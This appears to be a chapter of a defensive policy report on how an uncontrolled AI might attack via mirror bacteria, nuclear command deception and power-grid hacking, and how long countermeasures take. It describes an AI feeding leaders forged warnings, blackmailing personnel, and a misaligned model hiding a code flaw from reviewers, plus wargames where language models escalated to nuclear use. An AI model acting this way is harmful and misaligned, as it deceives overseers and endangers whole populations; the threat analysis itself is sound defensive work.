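The strongest reason to doubt the danger is that most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. It could live on simple nutrients that are identical to their own mirror images, but it might grow too slowly to compete with ordinary microbes. The scientists thought that some natural environments and the bodies of animals probably contain enough of these nutrients. They had indirect evidence of the danger, including experiments in which mirror proteins resisted digestion and provoked weak immune responses. The decisive experiment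 would require making the bacterium, which they wanted to prevent.

They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large, deliberate effort to create. They recommended that nobody create them unless strong new evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating them. They did not think built-in safety features justified an exception, because the features could fail or someone could remove them.

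Researchers and policymakers continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. These recommendations are not binding. There was fairly broad agreement that nobody should make a living mirror cell, but much less agreement on which research leading up to one should also stop. Mirror-image drugs could be valuable because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without a mirror organism. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued against halting research on mirror-image molecules over an organism that remains hypothetical.

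Buterin doubts that mirror life could give an AI a sudden, complete victory, and thinks it is intuitively easier to see how to defend against it. The first point seems right, since bacteria would take time to spread. The second is doubtful. Filters and ultraviolet lamps should work on bacteria of either handedness, and so should antibiotics whose molecules are the same as their mirror images. These defences could save many people indoors or in hospital, but they couldn't protect every farm, forest and ocean.

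### Hardware or restraint

Restraint costs far less than a shield and can begin before anyone knows how to build the weapon. It delays date A by making an attack harder to develop, whereas a shield would stop the attack itself.

A moratorium on making mirror cells would not bind an uncontrolled AI, but it would leave the AI with much less to work from. If people have never made a mirror cell, the AI has no sample to steal and no published method to copy. It would have to finish years of difficult laboratory research, probably with the help of specialists. Since the 2024 warning, those specialists are more likely to recognise what they are being asked to do and refuse. Suppliers could also question unusually large orders of mirror-image ingredients.

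This protection gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose creating mirror bacteria would take ten years, and AI could do six years of that work ten times faster but could not speed up the rest. The total would fall to 4.6 years. Automated laboratories could shorten it further and reduce the number of people who might object.

People have argued over restraint in nanotechnology for much longer. In 2000, Joy proposed giving up several emerging technologies, and the campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*). Freitas and Merkle object that a general ban would fail, and would mostly hold back the responsible groups that might develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British ban on private rocket experiments for the fact that German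 missiles later hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. One example cannot show that bans generally fail, and other events between 1875 and 1944 could have contributed to that outcome.

The objection is much weaker against a narrow ban. Freitas and Merkle themselves want to outlaw the most dangerous replicators while allowing safer factories, as Freitas had proposed in 2000. The restraint on mirror bacteria is similarly narrow and gives up few benefits. A government could hardly use the bacteria as a weapon without endangering its own people and crops. Defensive research would also be a weak justification for making them, because most work on detection and treatment needs only mirror molecules.

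For now, restraint is the better defence against both dangers. People could also build some of the hardware Freitas recommended, such as better environmental monitoring, without releasing any replicators. But monitoring only gives a warning, which might be of little use if a mirror bacterium had already spread through soil.

### Dating a technology that may never exist

Open Philanthropy found no consensus on when, "if ever", anyone might develop atomically precise manufacturing. Peterson and colleagues, writing before today's AI models, estimated that its most advanced form was decades away. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* considers the problem less urgent because the technology receives little funding. Low funding is a good reason to think that people will not build it soon through ordinary research, but a weaker reason to think that an AI that can do its own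 research will not.

A judge should first estimate the probability that the technology is possible at all, then ask when it might arrive if it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that free-living nanobots are possible and, if they are, a 30% chance that an AI will be able to build them by 2040. The chance of an attack becoming possible by then is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the first estimate were 60%, the result would be 18%. In the first case, an attack will probably never be possible, but a 6% chance that one becomes possible is still very large because it could kill everyone.

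The estimate of when advanced nanotechnology could arrive also has to allow for AI speeding up the research. Some advances should bring that date closer, such as a machine that can make many different dry structures on command, or one that can make most of its own parts. Better protein design alone should move it only a little.

There is much less doubt that mirror bacteria are possible. A mirror-image molecule behaves just like the original when everything around it is reversed too, so a complete mirror copy of a working bacterium should also work, given the right food. The main uncertainties are when someone could make one and how far it would spread. The scientists' estimate of at least a decade, adjusted for help from AI, gives a rough guess of 2031 to 2050 for A. A would fall late in that range only if funders kept refusing to support the work, suppliers monitored their orders, and governments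 turned the recommendation into law.

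## Protecting nuclear command from hacking and deception

The second attack on the 2022 list is to trick, bribe or hack humanity into all-out nuclear war. Governments have already built the weapons, so an uncontrolled AI would not need a laboratory, a factory or robots. It would have to convince the leaders of a nuclear-armed country that they were under attack or soon would be, or get someone to send an order the leaders had not given.

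Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests. Some people would probably survive, so the likely result is collapse rather than extinction. The war would also destroy power stations and data centres that the AI needed. Until robots could rebuild these, starting such a war would be a poor choice for an AI trying to survive, though it might still gain something by threatening to.

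### From a warning to a launch

The American process is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track missiles in flight. A warning system combines their data to assess whether an attack is under way. The system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

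If the warning looks real, officers brief the president in an emergency conference. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and uses a secret code to prove the order is genuine. The military then sends a coded message to submarines, bombers and missile silos, where crews check it before acting. By one estimate, about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support these steps.

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. A president who wanted to launch America's land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them might have under ten minutes to decide.

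An uncontrolled AI could give leaders false information, such as radar tracks of nonexistent missiles or forged intelligence about a rival's plans. It could interfere with communications, so that a rival's reassurance never arrives or leaders fear they are losing contact with their own forces. It could also deceive, bribe or blackmail the people who handle warnings, codes or weapons.

False information is probably the worst of these dangers, because it can lead to war even if every later step works perfectly. Codes can prove that an order came from the president, but not that the reported attack is real.

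In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alarm. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980, and the sensors again showed no missiles. These were accidents, but an AI trying to start a war would try to make the sensors show the same false attack as the warning screens, and would probably wait for a crisis in which leaders already expected one.

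In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI could not give a country a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal in a single strike. He reasons that the task is too complex, that nobody can rehearse it in the real world, and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep computers off networks.

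This is reassuring about a government that wants to attack and survive. An AI trying only to start a war would need much less, since it would not have to disable anyone's arsenal and might not need a particular side to win. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. If they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack first, even if the rival could never have done it. An AI could feed that fear with forged evidence, without hacking any nuclear computer.

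### The defences and how long they take

The lead times below are rough guesses.

| Defence | Main danger it reduces | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from outside networks | Hacking from a distance | Common already; years to rebuild a system that depends on connections |
| Independent sensors of different kinds | False warnings | In use in the US; 5 to 15 years for new satellites or radars |
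| Several people who must confirm an order | Forged orders and bribery | In use; months to improve checks and drills |
| Longer decision time | False warnings and forged intelligence | Days to change a policy; a decade or more if a country needs new forces |
| Hotlines between governments | Deception about a rival's intentions | Months |
| Checks on software and suppliers | Flaws hidden in equipment | 1 to 5 years, then continual |
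| Commitments to human control | Handing an AI the power to launch | Months to years to agree |

Nuclear command can never be completely isolated, because warning centres have to receive data, command posts have to send orders, and staff bring in new software and spare parts. Congress therefore requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack. It also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of the risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch, whether caused by a hacker or by anything else. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that military testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. That finding covered weapons in general rather than nuclear command.

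Using several sensors protects against false warnings only if their errors are independent. Suppose satellites and radars each had a 1% chance of giving a false warning during a particular crisis. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together one time in 10,000. But if an attacker had a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the software that combines their data, that corruption would be ten times as likely as the double error. A single failure that defeats several defences at once is called a *common-cause failure*. Officers who can still read each sensor separately, as they did in 1979, have some protection against it.

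Requiring several people to act makes bribery much harder, particularly if they work in different places and do not know one another. It protects less against deception, because crews train to obey a valid order quickly and cannot judge the reasons for it.

Hotlines are cheap and quick to set up. Washington and Moscow agreed to create their first direct link in June 1963, and it was working ten weeks later. An AI that can imitate voices and faces makes such links more valuable, provided each side can confirm who is at the other end. Hotlines also work only if both sides are willing to answer. China suspended several military channels with the United States in 2022, and the two countries took more than a year to restore them.

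Giving leaders more time may be the most useful change. The United States could stop planning to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. Officers could then wait to see whether a warhead explodes. Opponents of the change argue that an enemy might be more tempted to strike missiles it knew would stay in their silos, and that a first strike might kill the president or cut communications before any reply. The second objection is stronger, but delegated authority and command aircraft exist partly to address it. A country with few missiles and no submarines that could hide is less able to wait.

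Most public evidence concerns the United States, one of nine nuclear-armed countries. If each country had a 95% chance of resisting a serious attempt at deception, and the chances were independent, the chance that all nine would resist would be only 63%. A war between two smaller powers might stay regional, but an AI could choose the easiest place to start a war and then try to draw in the other nuclear powers.

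### Slow hardware and faster procedures

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, including about $154 billion for command, communications and warning (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Funding is available, but new equipment arrives slowly.

Submarines matter here because they allow a president to wait. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that it was about 65% complete in February 2026, that an admiral expected delivery in 2028, and that the first patrol was due by 2031. The Congressional Research Service has put the delay to delivery at about 17 months. The submarine adds no protection until it is on patrol, so the lead time is eleven years from the start of construction, and longer from the decision to build.

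The Navy also has to relay orders to submerged submarines, which it does partly through the E-6B, a converted Boeing 707 airliner that entered service in an earlier version in 1989. The GAO found that the Navy had delayed its decision to start producing a replacement by about a year, to April 2029 (Trevithick, *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*, 2026). Contractors are still trying to make the equipment light enough for the new aircraft. The Air Force has to replace more than 600 missile facilities for the new Sentinel missile at a cost of at least $141 billion, and GAO auditors expect delays to keep the old Minuteman III in service longer than planned. Congress also held back some Air Force money until it received a plan for a new airborne command post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

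If an uncontrolled AI gained the necessary hacking skill within three years, as guessed earlier, almost none of this hardware would arrive in time. The delay is less alarming because new hardware does not necessarily make deception harder, and some of it will contain more software and connections than what it replaces. Military officials have discussed linking nuclear and non-nuclear command systems and using more commercial technology, and either step could give an intruder more ways in.

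Most of the defences that could be ready by 2029 are procedures and software, which don't require major new hardware such as submarines. Governments could test hotlines against impersonation, allow more time for decisions and train officers to question what their screens show. They could also keep some old equipment that is hard to reach through a computer network.

### Keeping the decision with people

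On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The 2024 statement does not provide for inspections or penalties. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials who worked on nuclear policy, treat it as only a starting point. They also discuss Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to let a retaliatory order go out even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

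American law is also fairly weak. In December 2024, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. It sets no test for whether a system meets this standard.

A Senate committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026. Its draft of the next annual defence act would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. It also assigns the testing of military AI to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress had not passed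 the act by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

Governments' commitments not to give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons do not bind an uncontrolled AI, but they deny it the shortest route to a launch, which would be to take over an AI that already had that authority. They do not prevent an AI from shaping what the president sees. A president who has five minutes to decide and a summary written by a machine is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing with the summary.

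The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) proposes controls on AI used in or close to nuclear decisions, including independent review, records that auditors can inspect, stricter approval for riskier uses, and tests of how people behave when working with the system. Agencies could begin most of these within a year.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to find out what advice AI would give leaders who asked for it.

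*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports one of the first large experiments on whether language models escalate conflicts. The researchers tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

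In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and then do something else, and its options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is another small argument for giving leaders more time.

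These results are weak evidence about a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the rules gave the models a contest to win, and losing had no real consequences. The models may well have recognised that they were in a game. They also played the role of leaders, whereas a real system would more likely advise one. Neither experiment had people play the same games, so the 95% figure does not by itself show that AI is more reckless than human players would be.

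Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario or the instructions also affected the models' responses considerably. That sensitivity may be the most important finding for nuclear command, because an intruder who could alter an AI adviser's instructions might change its advice without breaking into anything else.

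### Letting an AI inspect the system

The same technology could also find flaws in nuclear computers before an enemy does. This is the hardest case in the 2022 argument, because officers may refuse to give a defensive AI the access it would need. But they could give it partial access in several ways.

The military could start with the commercial and open-source software in its nuclear command systems. Defensive AI can look for flaws in the public versions, and the military can install the repairs without revealing where it uses the software. This approach does not cover purpose-built code, which may matter most.

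To check secret software for flaws, the military could copy a model onto a computer with no outside connections, let it read the code there, and allow only a written report to leave. Human engineers would then make any repairs. Isolation keeps the code secret, but a misaligned model might still report most flaws and conceal one for another AI to use.

Reviewers could plant flaws of their own to test whether a model is concealing any. If a model hid one flaw in ten at random and could not tell planted flaws from real ones, a test with 50 planted flaws would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. The test would probably not expose a model that hid only one carefully chosen flaw. Using several models from different developers would help, unless the models shared blind spots or aims.

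Mathematical verification requires less trust. An engineer writes an exact description of what a program must and must not do, and someone proves that the code always meets it. An AI can write the proof, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects any that are wrong. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 11 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, so engineers have mostly verified only small components. AI is making such proofs much less laborious.

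It is often best to verify small components first. A proof could show, for example, that a message checker never accepts an order without a valid code. It could not show that the engineer's description was complete, that the hardware was sound, or that a radar picture was accurate. Verification therefore protects better against forged orders than against false information, which is the greater danger.

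Generous and colleagues want closer partnerships with AI companies and an isolated machine on which to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also warn that developers now train AI on published descriptions of how people detect its misbehaviour, and they compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. Any review of nuclear code would have to be kept out of that training data.

### Has the military refused?

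So far, the US military has been much keener on AI than the 2022 argument would lead one to expect. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was now "integral" to the command's work, where it helps to interpret large amounts of data, according to Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball sees this as a danger because faster operations may leave people less room to check decisions and the plans behind them.

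The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows how far the US military will go in using AI outside nuclear command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, said that AI tools sifted through huge amounts of data in seconds and that people still decided when to use force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. One of these tools, Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helps staff find and choose targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Many teams worked in parallel, so people may have spent much longer on each target than the average of 86 seconds, but the pace raises the question of how carefully they checked.

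One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so Maven's role in the deaths remains unknown. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

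The Iran war is good evidence that the military will trust AI when it wants speed, but poor evidence that it will open its most secret systems to inspection. An officer who accepts an AI's suggested targets in an ordinary war may still refuse to show it the code that authenticates a nuclear launch order. Maven also gives the military an immediate advantage in battle, while the only benefit of a security review is that a disaster doesn't happen.

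The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could also leave nuclear command without some of the best defensive AI, for reasons unrelated to whether the model is safe. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In this case, the developer wanted stricter limits than the military did.

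Pressure for more AI is growing. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that the department's rules on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of lessons from Iran. The concern in the 2022 argument was that officers would trust AI too little to let it defend them. They may instead come to rely on it for warning and planning before anyone has used it to check the underlying systems. An uncontrolled AI would then have one more source of information to corrupt.

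## Protecting software and the power grid

Disabling the power grid is the fourth attack on the 2022 list, and an AI could attempt it through software alone. The guesses above therefore place it among the first attacks that could become possible, perhaps as early as 2027. Defenders have to fix software flaws, which can take weeks, and protect and restart electrical equipment, some of which takes years to replace.

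### The life of a vulnerability

In 2026, AI found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of security code that manufacturers build into billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview built a working attack, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). wolfSSL's programmers have since fixed the flaw.

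Once a flaw is found, somebody has to reproduce it to confirm that it is real, then report it privately to the program's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. With a library like wolfSSL, each manufacturer then has to put the corrected code into its own products and issue an update. Each device remains vulnerable until its owner has tested and installed that update.

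By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever is sooner. This gives users time to update.

AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others. It can find a flaw and draft a patch within hours, but maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Installing the fix usually takes even longer. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, said that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The security company Synack reported an average of 38 days in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But Synack's figures come from organisations that pay for security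 testing, and these organisations probably fix flaws faster than most.

Suppose it takes one day to find a flaw, seven to confirm and report it, 14 to develop a patch and 75 to install the patch, for a total of 97 days. If AI could find the flaw and develop the patch instantly, the process would still take 82 days.

### From a contest to Project Glasswing

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, was an early public test of whether modern AI models could repair software automatically. Seven teams built systems that look for flaws and patch them without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems searched 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year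 earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so some accounts still use the lower figures of 77% and 61%.

Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams then searched other real software and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The 86% is the combined score of all seven teams on flaws that people had designed for the contest. It doesn't measure what share of naturally occurring flaws such systems would find. The contestants also didn't have to persuade anyone to install their patches.

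Mythos Preview was a much bigger step. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to selected defenders, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

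Companies with their own security staff have kept up best. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws, largely because they were fixing their own code. Volunteer maintainers had more trouble keeping up, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check. If he is right about the other models, attackers may need less time to catch up than Anthropic assumes.

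### Counting flaws and fixes

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes, finding only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 includes only those whose ledger entry has the status "fixed".

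The trend depends greatly on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that only 15 more flaws gained that status between early September and early November. But Anthropic's own count of patched flaws rose by 208 in about two months, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives for September. Even at that faster rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, and Anthropic keeps reporting more.

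Many of those flaws may not matter much. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. False alarms still take up the time of the people who write the fixes. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches in one cycle were low-priority work prompted by AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* (2026). Linux developers have also begun deleting old code that hardly anyone uses, which permanently removes its flaws.

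Anthropic's figures don't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, so they understate the progress. They also don't measure how many users have installed the patches.

The worldwide totals are harder to interpret. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that some of it comes from cataloguers adding old records. The totals may also omit flaws in small programs that AI writes for one-off use.

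Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that share has stayed steady. If it holds, doubling the number of published flaws would also double the number exploited. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. But *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no rise by July.

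Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its own list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that it had added 1,363 by mid-November, so the monthly rate more than doubled after June. According to the statistics site Zero Day Clock, such lists record when somebody noticed an attack, which may be long after it began. The site also does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the number of published flaws grows whenever more organisations gain the right to register them.

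These figures all describe what today's attackers do. A criminal gang needs only a few useful software flaws and may ignore the rest. An uncontrolled AI could use far more, and might keep them secret until it was ready to use them all at once.

The most useful number would be how many flaws defenders have not found, since in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model attackers can use only those. Testers could estimate it by comparing separate searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, including 40 that the first also found. The first search found half of the second's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, or 100 out of about 200. Together the two searches found 140, leaving about 60. The estimate would be too low if both searches used AI models that tend to miss the same flaws. Even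 so, a search of a power station's software by a much better model that found almost nothing new would be stronger evidence of safety than any count of patches.

### The outages of November 2026

More patches also mean more chances to break something. Microsoft's monthly release in November 2026 fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year before, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If each patch had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure, installing 63 would carry a 0.6% chance of at least one such failure, and installing 1,235 a 12% chance. Most organisations need many more patches than they used to, though few need all 1,235.

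In the same month, a series of failures hit large American institutions within about a week. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for over four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had trouble in the following days, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). One researcher calculated that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026).

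The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, together with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. The Transportation Department blamed a router that a contractor had added to the aviation network. Officials have directly linked only the NSA outage to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that institutions were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had recently found in the programming language PHP, and that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected.

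The evidence that hurried patching caused the November failures is therefore thin, but an earlier case shows how much damage a security update can do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate that the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies was $5.4 billion. Staff had to go to many of the machines and repair them by hand.

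Engineers can limit such damage by installing an update on a few machines first and waiting to see whether it causes problems. But each day of waiting leaves the other machines exposed, and attackers are getting faster. An uncontrolled AI could also break into a supplier and put its own code into an update, and the customers who update most promptly would then be the first to run that code.

### Equipment that cannot easily stop

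Power companies have ordinary office computers, but they also have *industrial control systems*, which open and close switches and regulate generators. These systems often stay in service for 20 years or more, and many older ones carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it.

Engineers may have to shut down a generator or substation to patch its controls, so they often wait for planned maintenance, which may be a year or more away. For some old equipment, there is no patch. Clubic describes a controller that runs refrigerators in French supermarkets. Its manufacturer stopped issuing patches in March 2026, and investigators found such controllers among the equipment that saboteurs had hacked at about 700 supermarkets. France blames the sabotage on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. When VulnCheck published further flaws in one of these devices, somebody tried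 to exploit them within an hour and 40 minutes.

Leo Simonovich, who runs the industrial cybersecurity business at Siemens Energy, expects more equipment to end up in this position. He argues in the trade magazine POWER that suppliers will stop fixing older versions of their software because they can't fix everything. He advises operators to divide their networks, allow only approved programs to run and keep clean copies of their systems. His company sells this kind of protection, but the advice is standard and mostly doesn't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

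Separating the control network from the office network and the internet is probably the most valuable of these measures. A one-way link can send readings out to the office while physically blocking commands from coming back in, and a utility could install such links within months. But separation can fail. The Stuxnet program, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, probably crossed into the isolated network on a USB stick. Separation also helps little if the company can't operate without its office computers. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline to the eastern United States for about five days as a precaution after criminals attacked its business network.

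### What hackers have done to power grids

In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also wrecked some communications equipment, so the companies ran parts of the network manually for months. A company with newer, more automated substations and fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

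A year later, a more automated attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment to prevent damage, so that workers restoring the power would unknowingly destroy equipment. The attempt failed because of the hackers' mistakes.

Software can cause physical damage. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by rapidly opening and closing the switch that connected it to the grid.

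In December 2025, hackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment but did not cause a blackout. Large grids can keep running after losing many small generators at once, which gives some protection against an attacker who gets into only the weakest sites. An AI with hundreds of agents might hit far more sites at once, particularly if the sites all used the same manufacturer's equipment.

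### Hours, days and months without power

The longest blackout that hackers are publicly known to have caused lasted hours. Blackouts from accidents and storms give a better idea of what a much worse attack would do.

| Blackout | Cause | People affected | Duration | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hackers | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | None reported |
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | Overgrown trees and a failed alarm program | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in places | About 90 in New York City |
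| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Uncontrolled rise in voltage | Over 50 million people | About 16 hours | At least 7 |
| Texas, 2021 | Extreme cold | About 4.5 million homes and businesses | Several days | 246 from the storm as a whole |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Hurricane | 3.3 million people | 11 months for the last customers | About 2,975 from the storm as a whole |

The figures for New York and Puerto Rico are both statistical estimates of extra deaths. The Puerto Rico estimate comes from researchers at George Washington University.

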